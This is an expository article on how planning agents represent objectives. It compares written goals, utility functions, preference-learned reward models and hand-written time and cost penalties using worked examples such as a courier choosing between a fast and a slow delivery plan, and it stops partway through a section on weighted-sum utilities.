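# Goal achievement versus learned user preferences in planning agents, with and without a reward model

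## What are goals, preferences and reward models in a planning agent?

A planning agent, or planner, is a system that predicts the results of possible courses of action and chooses among them. Route-finding software and warehouse robots both do this. To choose, the system needs a standard for comparing predicted results. Engineers usually either write down a goal, such as "the parcel is at the clinic", or collect people's judgements of the system's behaviour and train on them. This choice is distinct from whether the finished system contains a reward model, a separate learned function that scores behaviour, though the two questions are easy to confuse.

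Suppose a dispatcher tells a courier agent to get a parcel to a clinic, and the agent finds two plans. The slow plan takes 5 hours and succeeds with probability 0.99. The fast plan takes 1 hour and succeeds with probability 0.95. The parcel may hold routine papers or a vaccine that spoils.

### Outcomes and goals

In *Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) give a planner three inputs: descriptions of the starting state, the available actions and the goal. Their standard example is Rob, a delivery robot that moves between a coffee shop, a mail room, a laboratory and Sam's office. A state records Rob's location and four yes-or-no facts (whether Rob has coffee, whether Sam wants coffee, whether mail is waiting, and whether Rob has the mail), so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. Each action has a precondition and an effect. For example, Rob can pick up coffee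 only at the coffee shop and only when not already holding any; afterwards Rob has coffee and nothing else has changed. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that ends with Sam no longer wanting coffee. Starting from the laboratory, Rob can do this in five actions: two moves to the coffee shop, a pick-up, a move to the office and a delivery.

A goal is a condition that an outcome either meets or does not meet, such as "Sam no longer wants coffee." If Rob first does a full lap of the building, his plan takes nine actions instead of five but still meets this goal.

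The outcome is much broader than the goal because it covers everything about how a plan turns out that someone may care about, including what happens along the way and when. Cold coffee, a puddle in the corridor and a forty-minute wait are all part of the outcome of Rob's trip, even though none of the 64 states represents them.

Goals come in several kinds. An achievement goal must hold at the end (Sam has coffee), a maintenance goal must hold throughout (Rob never hurts anyone), and a transient goal must hold at some point during the plan. Poole and Mackworth also list resource goals, such as using as little fuel as possible. These are satisfied by degree, so they are really preferences. When actions can fail, no plan guarantees the goal, and the natural extension is to maximise the probability of achieving it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an optimal goal-directed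 agent as one that does this.

### Preference orders and utility

A preference order is a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. In an example from Poole and Mackworth, Sam prefers cappuccino to black coffee and black coffee to tea. That ranking is ordinal, meaning that only the order matters. Often the size of the differences matters too. Sam might put up with more mess in the kitchen for exceptionally good coffee, and a ranking of drinks alone can't represent that tradeoff.

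Because a planner rarely knows how its actions will turn out, it also needs to rank gambles. A probability distribution over outcomes goes by the name of a lottery, and each of the courier's plans is one. Poole and Mackworth set out six conditions that a sensible ranking of lotteries should satisfy. Transitivity is the best known. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, only poorer. If a ranking satisfies all six conditions, then every outcome has a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. (People break these conditions fairly often, so the theorem describes a consistent chooser rather than a typical one.)

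The proof constructs the utilities by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome in between, there is a gamble between the best and worst that the agent finds equally good, and the outcome's utility is the probability of the best in that gamble. For example, if Sam likes cappuccino best and tea least, and is indifferent between a guaranteed black coffee and a 70% chance of cappuccino with a 30% chance of tea, then black coffee has utility 0.7. A machine that makes cappuccino 60% of the time and tea otherwise has an expected utility of 0.6, so Sam should choose the black coffee.

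Multiplying all these utilities by ten and adding three would not change any of Sam's choices. For this reason, Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a utility or reward of, say, 4.3 has meaning only through the preferences it represents. Two different sets of numbers mean the same thing when they produce the same ranking.

In this notation the courier's two plans look like this, with u for utility:

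EU(slow) = 0.99 × u(arrives after 5 hours) + 0.01 × u(never arrives)

EU(fast) = 0.95 × u(arrives after 1 hour) + 0.05 × u(never arrives)

The dispatcher's instruction fixes none of the three utilities, and they need not be the same for papers as for a vaccine.

A preference order does not have to come from the people it is supposed to describe. Poole and Mackworth observe that Google Maps, when they were writing, assumed that every user wanted the shortest travel time. This is a valid way to rank routes, but a designer chose it, and some users would prefer a more scenic route.

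### Trajectories, policies and rewards

Much of the work on learning from people comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and feedback. In this field, a trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run of an agent. For example, the courier loads the parcel at the depot, turns left at the junction and hands the parcel over at the clinic. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The courier's policy might be to turn left at a closed bridge nine times out of ten. A language model is also a policy, since it assigns a probability to each possible next word given the text so far.

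A reward function assigns a number to each step of a trajectory, and the sum of these numbers is the trajectory's score. Often the sum includes a discount factor, a multiplier that shrinks rewards more the later they come. A utility function instead scores the outcome as a whole.

A written goal can become a reward function in more than one way. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) gives the two usual conventions. The agent receives either a reward only on reaching the goal or a constant penalty at every step until it gets there. If the reward is 1 on arrival, with no discounting, a delivery that needs 10 steps and one that needs 40 both score 1. If the penalty is 1 per step, they score −10 and −40. Both reward functions encode "get there", but the second also favors faster deliveries, which the goal did not specify.

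### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

For some tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. A good backflip is hard to define in terms of joint angles and velocities, but most people can recognise one. The researchers showed raters pairs of clips of the agent, each clip one to two seconds long. Raters marked which clip was better, that both were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. A typical answer took three to five seconds. The researchers used the answers to train a reward model, which is a separate function, usually a neural network, that learns to predict reward, in most cases from human feedback.

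To get from choices to scores they needed an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each option has a hidden score, and that the chance of someone preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.6, the difference is 0.4. Since e^−0.4 is about 0.67, the probability of preferring A is 1/1.67, or about 0.60. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 0.8 gives about 0.69. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

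To fit the model, researchers start with the choices people made and adjust the network's scores until the formula makes those choices as likely as possible. In practice, they minimise a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each actual choice. If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.6, the loss is about 0.51 when a rater picks A and about 0.91 when a rater picks B. If 60 raters in 100 pick A, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 0.4, so training settles there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

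The formula uses only the differences between scores, so scores of 101.0 and 100.6 fit the data as well as 1.0 and 0.6. A reward model's raw score therefore doesn't measure how good something is. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons left out of its training data, and by how a system trained on it behaves.

For a clip or a whole trajectory, the score in the formula is the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps. Christiano and colleagues left out discounting, which they note treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen within the clip. That assumption is harmless for a two-second clip but would be strange for a five-hour delivery. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) uses the same formula with a discount factor inside the sum, so later steps count for less. In both cases, the modeller decides how timing affects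 the score before raters make any comparisons.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the labels as judgements made under instructions and time pressure, on which reasonable people may disagree, and warns that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Disagreement between raters is harder to handle. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons from many people yields a single score that depends on how the researchers sampled and combined the answers, and calling that score "human preference" hides those choices.

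### Fit, then optimise

A reward model can't act on its own, so in the second stage engineers train a policy to score well on it. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the two stages ran at the same time. The policy produced new clips, people compared some of them, the reward model was trained on their answers, and the policy was trained on the updated scores. Raters saw less than 1% of what the agent did. Between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time was enough for the agent to learn most of the standard tasks tested, and about an hour was enough for novel behaviours such as a backflip.

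With language models the second stage usually carries a restraint. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes the objective as

maximise E[r̂(y)] − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r̂(y) is the reward model's score for a response y, E is the average over responses that the policy π produces, and π_ref is the policy before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. The number τ sets how strongly that movement is penalized, so a higher τ keeps π closer to π_ref, even when moving further would raise the score.

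### Two questions, four combinations

Whatever the source of a planning agent's objective, data can shape the agent's behaviour either directly or through a reward model, and examples of every combination exist.

| Source of the objective | With a separate reward model | Without a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Written goal | A verifier for school maths problems | STRIPS, the planner in the robot Shakey |
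| User feedback | The original ChatGPT | A chatbot trained with direct preference optimisation |

The scheme of preconditions and effects that Rob uses is named after STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Its designers gave it a goal, and it searched for a plan. STRIPS had no reward model and learned nothing from users, so the absence of a reward model does not imply that an agent learned from users.

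Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, covers the methods in the other three cells. OpenAI used the two-stage method for ChatGPT, fitting a reward model to people's rankings of responses and then training ChatGPT against it. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on the same kind of comparisons, without a separate scoring network. The maths verifier is a neural network that learns to predict whether a worked solution is correct from examples marked right or wrong. Those marks follow a written standard, that the answer must be correct, rather than anyone's preferences, but the verifier is still a separate learned scorer.

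"User feedback" often comes from people who are not users. Christiano and colleagues, for example, hired contractors and gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task. Methods described as learning without a reward function may still fit a reward model. Driss and colleagues describe agents that learn from human feedback "without requiring predefined reward functions", but their method trains a neural network to predict reward from comparisons, which removes only the need to write the function by hand.

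Some real systems fall into more than one cell. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 partly with verifiable rewards, where a program rather than a learned scorer checks the answer. That stage belongs in the same cell as STRIPS. A later stage added reward models for people's preferences, which puts it in the same cell as ChatGPT.

The courier agent could go in any of the four cells. Its designers could have it search for plans that end with the parcel at the clinic. They could instead train a network on past deliveries, marked complete or incomplete, and have the agent pick the plan that the network scores highest. A third option is to ask dispatchers to choose between pairs of past deliveries, fit a reward model to their choices and train the agent against it. The fourth is to train the agent on those choices directly. In the last two cases, what the agent learns about speed depends on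 which pairs the dispatchers saw and whether anyone told them what was in the parcel.

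## What does a goal leave out?

In a classic automated planning exercise, a hungry monkey is in a room with bananas hanging from the ceiling, too high to reach, and a box it can push under them and climb. The goal is usually just that the monkey has the bananas. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, point out how much that goal ignores. The monkey might get the bananas in a minute or take all afternoon. It might get one banana or twenty, slip on a peel along the way, or win the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are worse for the monkey than many without, but a planner that considers only the goal treats all outcomes with bananas as equally good.

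Having a goal can't mean preferring every outcome that meets it to every outcome that doesn't, and this definition works even less well with several goals. In *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, Doyle and Wellman (1994) take someone who wants high pay and short hours. Under this definition, every well-paid job is at least as good as every badly paid one, and every job with short hours is at least as good as every job with long hours. A well-paid job with long hours and a badly paid job with short hours are then each at least as good as the other, so they tie, and someone who would rather have the money has no way to say so. Doyle and Wellman prove that with any number of goals, as long as no goal implies another, outcomes fall into just three grades: those that meet every goal, those that meet none, and those that meet some, so with ten goals, meeting nine is no better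 than meeting one.

### Better, all else being equal

The definition that Wellman and Doyle settle on is weaker. A condition is a goal if meeting it is at least as good as not meeting it, with everything else about the outcome unchanged. To pin down "everything else", they describe each outcome as a list of features, one of which is the condition itself. They call such a description a framing. If G is the condition and w stands for all the other features, then G is a goal when

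(G, w) is at least as good as (not G, w), for every w where both outcomes are possible.

Under this definition, a hungry monkey with a lottery win can be better off than a monkey with bananas and a broken leg, because the two outcomes differ in more than bananas. But there must be no w for which having the bananas is worse than not having them.

The drawback is that goals now rank very few pairs of outcomes. Goals alone rank one outcome above another only if the first meets every goal the second meets and the two match in everything the goals don't cover. For example, the goal "the parcel is at the clinic" doesn't rank a delivery after one hour against a delivery after five hours, because the two differ in delivery time, which the goal doesn't cover.

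It can also be hard to tell when all else is equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) gives the example of a man who prefers red wine to white, all else being equal, but not if the red is poisonous and the white isn't. On one reading, a poisoned red and a safe white differ in more than colour, so all else isn't equal. Another reading takes the phrase to mean "all else being normal", since wine normally has no poison in it. A planner that uses the first reading needs poison on its list of features. If the designer left it off, the planner will treat the two glasses as differing only in colour and pour the red.

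### Value that depends on context

Some features of an outcome have context-dependent value, meaning they are valuable in some circumstances and worthless or harmful in others. Wellman and Doyle imagine someone who wants to stay out of the rain, wants a dog without fleas, and likes wearing a raincoat in the rain but not otherwise. If the features are simply "wearing a raincoat", "out in the rain" and "dog has no fleas", then staying out of the rain and having a flea-free dog are both goals. Neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal, because the preference reverses with the weather. Speed is somewhat similar for the courier, since it matters a great deal for a vaccine and hardly at all for routine papers.

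Describing the same outcomes with different features can hide the reversal. For example, we can keep "wearing a raincoat" and the dog, but replace "out in the rain" with two features, "wearing a raincoat and not in the rain" and "no raincoat and not in the rain". These four features still distinguish every outcome. But in dry weather, taking off the coat now changes three features at once, so the comparison is excluded because all else is no longer equal. Only the comparisons in the rain remain, and there the coat is better. Wearing a raincoat has therefore become a goal, although nobody's preferences have changed.

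Wellman and Doyle prove a general version of this. If a condition is better than its opposite in some contexts and worse in others, then some description makes the condition a goal and another makes its opposite a goal. A planner's description is its list of state variables, and an engineer who draws up that list may not realise that it affects what counts as a goal.

They suggest three repairs. The designer can build the context into the goal ("wearing a raincoat or not in the rain"), look for a more basic goal that explains the preference ("being dry"), or apply the goal only in the relevant circumstances. For the courier, the third might be "if the parcel is a vaccine, arrive within two hours". All three work well when the designer already knows which contexts matter. Wellman and Doyle (1992), in *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, doubt that anyone can specify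 preferences over a whole domain in advance. In their example of a large military transport operation, a planner working at a high level might consider only money and whether the required cargo moves, but one working out the details must also consider timeliness, safety and the strain on vehicles.

Even a condition that is a goal under every description can be a bad thing to pursue, because the definition holds everything else fixed, while real plans change many things at once. Feldman and Sproull (1977), in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, assign utilities to the monkey's problem. Being fed adds 200, climbing the box subtracts 20, eating the bananas subtracts 5, and walking subtracts 1 per unit of distance. If giving up scores 0 and the walking and pushing together subtract more than 175, the monkey does better to stay hungry, even though being fed is better than being hungry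 with all else equal. This is why Wellman and Doyle warn that achieving a goal need not raise expected utility.

### When the chance of success is enough

Haddawy and Hanks (1998) show in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* that maximising the probability of the goal always agrees with maximising expected utility only if utility has exactly two levels, a high value for every outcome that meets the goal and a low value for every outcome that doesn't. They first proved this in 1990.

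It is easy to see why two levels are enough. Call them H and L. Then a plan's expected utility is

L + (H − L) × P(goal)

and this rises whenever the probability of the goal rises.

To see why nothing else will do, suppose that some successes are better than others. A good success is worth a, a poor success is worth b, and failure is worth f, with a > b > f. One plan gives a good success with probability p and otherwise fails. A rival plan gives a poor success with the slightly higher probability p + ε and otherwise fails. The rival is more likely to achieve the goal, but its expected utility is lower by

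p(a − b) − ε(b − f)

which is positive as long as ε is small enough. So if successes differ in value at all, there is some pair of plans that the probability of success ranks the wrong way round. The same goes for failures. A planner that cares only about success would accept a much worse kind of failure (the van in the river rather than the parcel back at the depot) for a tiny improvement in the odds.

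This result is about all possible plans, but in a particular case the most reliable plan may well be the best one. When several plans are certain to succeed, as with Rob's lap of the building, the goal is no reason to choose one over another.

### Four omissions

A simple goal is a condition tested once, when the plan ends. Haddawy and Hanks list four kinds of thing that it leaves out, starting with time. A simple goal can't express a deadline, or a maintenance goal such as keeping the temperature between 65 and 75 degrees from nine to five. It also can't express prevention, where one thing must become true without another becoming true in the meantime.

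Goals also leave out how to trade one off against another. Someone who asks for three library books would presumably still like two if the third is out on loan, but a planner whose goal is all three treats two as a complete failure. Giving each book its own value and adding the values up solves this problem, but the same method fails for a truck that must be fueled and loaded by 7 a.m., because a loaded truck with no fuel is of little use. Haddawy and Hanks therefore treat fuel and load as parts of a single goal. They distinguish this from a practical conflict between goals. If the only road to the depot is muddy, the truck can't be both clean and at the depot by noon, but its owner may still value each separately.

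Third, a goal leaves out the value of partial satisfaction. Delivering three tons of rock may be better than delivering two, while anything under two tons is useless. A goal of "at least two tons" includes the threshold but omits the benefit of the extra ton, and a goal of "three tons" omits the value of delivering two.

Finally, a goal leaves out incidental costs and benefits, such as fuel, money and wear on equipment. Feldman and Sproull show how these interact with reliability. In one version of their problem, some boxes are wood and others are cardboard, which won't hold the monkey. Box B has the lowest cost, so box C is the better choice only if its chance of being wooden exceeds B's by more than 0.11. If costs were ignored, any higher chance would be enough.

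### The courier's decision

The courier's slow plan takes 5 hours and the fast plan takes 1. Suppose that arriving after one hour has a utility of 1 and never arriving has a utility of 0, and that each additional hour lowers the utility by 0.1 if the parcel is a vaccine and by 0.005 if it is papers. Arriving after five hours then has a utility of 0.6 for the vaccine and 0.98 for the papers.

| Plan | Chance of delivery | Expected utility, vaccine | Expected utility, papers |
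|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 | 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.970 |
| Fast | 0.95 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |

A planner that maximises the chance of delivery chooses the slow plan for both the papers and the vaccine. This is the better choice for the papers, by a margin of 0.02, but for the vaccine it loses more than a third of the fast plan's expected utility.

The best plan changes when each hour of delay lowers a plan's value by about 0.01. A dispatcher who would accept more than about a 1% chance of losing the parcel to deliver it an hour sooner should choose the fast plan. The numbers for the vaccine and the papers are far from this threshold, on opposite sides, so they don't need to be very accurate for the courier to choose correctly.

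If the courier can't tell whether a parcel contains vaccines or papers, the fast plan is better on average once more than about 5% of parcels are vaccines. This assumes that a prompt delivery is equally good, and a lost parcel equally bad, in both cases. Losing a vaccine is probably worse than losing papers, which would change the calculation.

There is a way to get these answers while still talking about goals, and it shows a limit of the two-level result. Suppose the clinic has a strict deadline but the courier doesn't know what it is. The deadline is certainly more than one hour away, and there is a 60% chance that it is more than five hours away. The slow plan then meets the deadline with probability 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594, and the fast plan with probability 0.95. These are exactly the expected utilities for the vaccine. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead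 of utility functions*, prove that this works in general. Any suitably scaled utility function over a single ordered quantity can be read as the chance that each result meets an uncertain target:

u(x) = P(x meets the target)

The two-level result therefore counts against goals with a known, fixed threshold. If the threshold is uncertain, maximising the chance of success can reproduce a smoothly falling utility. Bordley and LiCalzi think people may find probabilities easier to supply than utilities. Someone still has to supply those probabilities, though, and the deadline for papers needs a different set.

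The target must also be statistically independent of the plan's result, which it would not be if the same traffic jam delayed both the van and the clinic's appointments. The equivalence is guaranteed only for a single attribute, such as arrival time. According to *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*, it can fail when utility depends on several attributes, such as a courier's arrival time, fuel use and breakages.

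### Subgoals that nobody mentions

In the courier example the dispatcher knew that time mattered and didn't say so. People also leave things out because they can't imagine a plan without them. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tourist who asks an agent for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and assumes that any route crosses the river and goes through the city centre, which they would like to see. The agent knows that some roads are closed and sends the tourist by metro. The tourist reaches the museum, which meets the stated goal, but misses the city centre.

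Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every route to the goal passes through it. Problems arise when a state is a bottleneck in the user's picture of the world but not in the agent's. Their method starts from a set of guesses about what the user believes and finds the bottlenecks in each one. It tests a state by making the penalty for entering it larger than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best route still has a positive value, the state can be avoided and is not a bottleneck. The remaining states are candidates for unstated subgoals. If the agent can visit all of them, it does so without asking. Otherwise it asks the user about individual candidates, beginning with the ones it can't reach, until it finds a plan that covers everything the user wants or establishes that none exists.

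In mazes on an 8-by-8 grid, this method needed an average of 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 for an agent that asked about every candidate. In a four-room layout of the same size, both needed an average of 3.2. The preparation took about five minutes of computing for a world of only 64 states, so larger problems will need a faster method.

Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked about every possible location or action and one that asked a single targeted question. About 69% said they would rather buy the one that asked a single question. This preference may reflect a dislike of long questionnaires more than the value of subgoals, since the exhaustive robot asked 22 questions in one of the two scenarios. The method also assumes that users can correctly say which states they care about. That looks like a strong assumption, since the participants' responses fit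 the best way of carrying out the task only 68% of the time.

A bigger limitation is that the method only looks for states a user thinks are unavoidable. It could reveal that the tourist wants to see the city centre, but probably not that they dislike crowded trains. Unstated requirements remain a problem for language-model agents more generally. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on requests with requirements that users expect but don't mention, and the best model met all of them in 48.3% of scenarios.

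### What goals are good for

Despite these omissions, planning researchers have mostly used simple goals. Haddawy and Hanks reviewed the proceedings of three planning conferences from 1992 to 1996 and found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and clearly defined success. Of these, 55 defined it as achieving a simple goal. They also identify three purposes that goals serve in a planner, none of which a utility function serves well on its own.

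Goals are easier to communicate than utility functions. "Get the parcel to the clinic" is six words long, while a utility function needs a value for every arrival time and every kind of parcel. Bordley and LiCalzi add that targets are easier to monitor, which helps explain why large organisations rely on them. According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), the statistician Glenn Shafer argues that a theory of decision should start from goals, because people have to construct what they value and goals are the clearest things they construct. But Shafer defines a goal as something a person decides to value whatever else happens, and the value of many things people want, such as the raincoat, depends on what else happens.

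Goals also direct the search for a plan. In the earlier example of Rob and the coffee, only one action, delivering coffee in Sam's office, achieves the goal. To do that, Rob must be in the office with coffee, which means first going to the coffee shop and picking some up. The planner has worked out most of the plan by reasoning backwards, without considering the mail at all. A planner might instead have only a black box that takes two complete outcomes and returns the better one. According to Haddawy and Hanks, it would have to invent whole plans, predict every result and compare them, with no indication of how to improve a bad plan or whether a partial plan was promising. They propose keeping the goal and attaching utilities for things like missed deadlines and fuel, so that the planner can still use the goal to guide its search.

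Finally, a goal limits how far ahead the planner looks. The monkey's planner can stop once the monkey has the bananas, and doesn't need to consider lottery draws ten years from now. Wellman and Doyle similarly note that a planner can check whether it has met a goal without comparing its plan to every alternative. But stopping at the goal also means ignoring whatever the plan causes afterwards. If the courier hands over the vaccine and leaves the van blocking the ambulance bay, the delivery still counts as a complete success.

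## Can time, cost and context be written into the objective by hand?

The simplest fix is to penalize time. Suppose the courier earns 1 point for a delivery and loses c points for each hour on the road, whether or not the parcel arrives. The slow plan then scores 0.99 − 5c and the fast plan 0.95 − c, so they tie at the threshold found earlier, 0.01 per hour. The penalty must be above that threshold for the vaccine and below it for the papers.

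Discounting has the same problem. If the courier plans in steps of one hour and γ is the discount factor, a delivery after t hours scores γ^t. The slow plan scores 0.99 × γ^5 and the fast plan 0.95 × γ, and these are equal when γ is about 0.9897. With a factor of 0.995 the slow plan scores higher, 0.966 to 0.945, and with a factor of 0.9 the fast plan scores higher, 0.855 to 0.585. The contents of the parcel don't affect either result, so no single factor can select the fast plan for one parcel and the slow plan for another.

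Discounting also assumes that each extra hour removes the same fraction of the remaining value, as if there were a constant chance every hour that the delivery stopped mattering. That may be a fair model of an impatient customer, but it's a poor one of a vaccine that keeps for four hours in a cool box and then spoils. Discounting is attractive mainly because it is convenient. In *Planning-Task Transformations for Soft Deadlines*, Koenig (2000) takes planning tasks for delivery robots whose utility falls exponentially with time and converts them into ones that variants of standard planners can solve.

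An objective that penalizes time but doesn't reward arrival breaks down when every plan can fail, because a courier that never arrives accumulates cost forever, which makes the expected cost of every plan infinite. The designer can fix this by letting the agent give up for a fixed penalty, D. If each hour costs 1, the slow plan (5 hours, 1% chance of failure) costs 5 + 0.01D and the fast plan (1 hour, 5% chance of failure) costs 1 + 0.05D, so the slow plan has the lower cost once D exceeds 100. But Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that for any penalty or discount factor, there is some problem in which the planner will choose a less reliable plan to reduce cost. A designer who wants reliability to come first therefore has to reset the penalty or discount factor for each new problem.

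### Two rates of impatience in one agent

One way to write time into the objective is to give vaccines one discount factor and papers another. This works as long as each trip carries one kind of parcel, but it can fail when an agent has to add up objectives with different discount factors.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with a procrastinator who chooses between work and play at every step. Play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so its value halves with each step of delay. Work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Playing for ever is worth 1.00 in total and working for ever is worth 3.00. The best plan is to play once and then work for ever, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20. So the agent plays today and intends to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same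 choice with the same numbers and plays again, so it ends up playing for ever, which is the worst of the three plans.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. A reward function that depends only on the current situation and action cannot combine objectives with arbitrary discount factors and also meet some fairly mild conditions. One of these is that the agent must rank tomorrow's choices the same way today as it will tomorrow.

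Giving the agent a memory solves this problem, and one extra number per objective is enough. After one round of play, the agent multiplies the weight of play by 0.5 and the weight of work by 0.9. Playing again before starting work is now worth 0.25 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 2.70, so the agent stops playing and works. However, the preferences it had at the first step now govern everything it does later. Pitis suggests letting the old weights fade gradually, which gives up a little consistency.

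### Goal first, cost second

A designer who doesn't want to decide how much cost success is worth can use cost only to break ties. The planner finds the plans with the highest probability of reaching the goal and picks the one with the lowest cost. Under this rule Rob no longer does a lap of the building on his way to deliver coffee, because the direct route is just as likely to succeed and takes fewer actions. The rule doesn't change the courier's choice, because the courier's two plans have different probabilities of success.

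The rule's flaw is clear when two plans are almost equally likely to succeed. Freire and Delgado compare a plan that succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000 with one that succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. The rule selects the first. They prove that it can select a plan with an arbitrarily large extra cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability.

They propose scoring each run of the agent as

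U = u(total cost) + K if the agent reaches the goal

where u falls as the cost rises but stays between fixed limits. If those limits are one unit apart and K is greater than 1, every success outscores every failure, but the planner can still accept a slightly riskier plan that is much cheaper. The size of K limits how much risk it will accept. In the courier's case, a K of 23.75 or more guarantees the slow plan, whatever the costs. With a smaller K, the choice can depend on u.

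Freire and Delgado tested this on a simulated river, 5 squares wide and 100 long, with a waterfall at one end and a bridge at the other. The bridge is perfectly safe but takes 201 steps, and an agent following the goal-first rule always goes that way. With K set to 1, the agent crossed successfully more than 96% of the time in all three currents. In the two weaker currents, the bridge was never the best choice.

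Requiring every success to outrank every failure brings back the definition of a goal that Wellman and Doyle rejected, because a delivery after ten years would outrank an attempt that the courier abandons after ten minutes. A designer can avoid this by choosing a smaller K, which then sets how much a success is worth. The designer still has to change the function u depending on what is in the parcel.

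### Soft goals

Net-benefit planning sets that price openly. Benton (2012), in *Partial Satisfaction Planning*, gives each goal a value and each action a cost, and the planner maximises

net benefit = total value of the goals achieved − total cost of the actions used

Every goal is now soft, meaning that a plan may skip it. A Mars rover with a limited battery can visit only the sites that are worth the trip. If an experiment is worth 100 and reaching it costs 90, going there adds 10 to the plan's value. If every site costs more to reach than it is worth, the best plan is to stay put.

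Adding up the values of individual goals fails for a pair of shoes, as it did for the truck that needed both fuel and a load. Benton solves this by attaching extra values to sets of goals. For example, each shoe could be worth 0 and the pair 50, or two cars could be worth 10 each, minus 6 for owning both. Ten goals have 1,023 possible combinations. Most would need no extra value, but somebody has to know which ones do.

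Benton handles lateness with a soft deadline, which a plan can miss but is penalized for missing. The penalty is zero up to the deadline, then rises in a straight line to a maximum, where it stays. If the vaccine's penalty starts at one hour and reaches its maximum of 1 at eleven hours, a five-hour delivery loses 0.4, leaving the 0.6 used earlier. For the papers, the penalty would reach its maximum at 201 hours. Two soft deadlines can thus express preferences that no single discount factor could. However, Benton's planners assume that actions have known results, so they would have to be extended to weigh a 0.99 chance of delivery against a 0.95 chance.

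PDDL3, the third version of the Planning Domain Definition Language, which researchers use to write planning problems, also includes soft goals. A designer can set a penalty for failing to meet a soft goal. The 2006 International Planning Competition included a track for such problems, and Benton's team won an award with a planner that translated the penalties into net benefit.

Deadline penalties in PDDL3 come in steps, so a designer has to approximate a steadily rising penalty with a series of deadlines, such as hourly ones that each add 0.1 if the vaccine is late. Benton found that a planner could sometimes discard bad plans sooner with stepped penalties than with smoothly increasing ones. The best results overall came from starting with coarse steps and refining them.

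### If it rains, then wear the coat

Some preferences apply only in certain circumstances, and planning languages can express these too. *Specifying and computing preferred plans* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2011) uses the example of Claire, who wants dinner. Her preferences can cover the whole course of a plan (never drive while it's snowing) or rank alternatives by their distance from the ideal (0 for spaghetti, 0.4 for pizza, 0.5 for crêpes). They can also be conditional. If Claire has the ingredients for something she can make, she prefers to stay in and cook. The designer can combine preferences by adding their scores or ranking them by importance.

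Conditions often have exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions. A supplier wants to deliver parts within 24 hours, but not to a customer whose account is overdue, unless that customer is important enough. *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier, 1994) handles this with statements of the form "ideally B, given A", which means that B is true in the best of the situations where A is true. Someone can then consistently prefer coffee in general, tea if the urn is empty and coffee will take a while, and coffee after all if it's also late at night. The raincoat preference is easy to write as "ideally a coat, given rain" and "ideally no coat, given dry weather".

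The courier example is harder because "ideally within an hour, given a vaccine" doesn't specify how much risk an early arrival is worth. Boutilier ranks situations by preference and by likelihood, but the two scales aren't comparable, so the planner can't weigh time saved against added risk. One decision rule he considers instead is to choose the action with the best worst case. The worst case for both of the courier's plans is a lost parcel, so this rule ranks them equally.

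Boutilier notes that a full numerical calibration of someone's preferences takes at least as many questions as there are possible situations. That means at least 64 questions for Rob's world, and more than a million for a world with twenty yes-or-no facts. Boutilier therefore has the planner assume that users have no preferences beyond those they state. Some such assumption seems hard to avoid, but it leaves the problem of the poisoned wine unsolved.

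### Adding up goals and resources

The most complete of the hand-written objectives is the utility function that Haddawy and Hanks build around goals. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + … + k_R U_R

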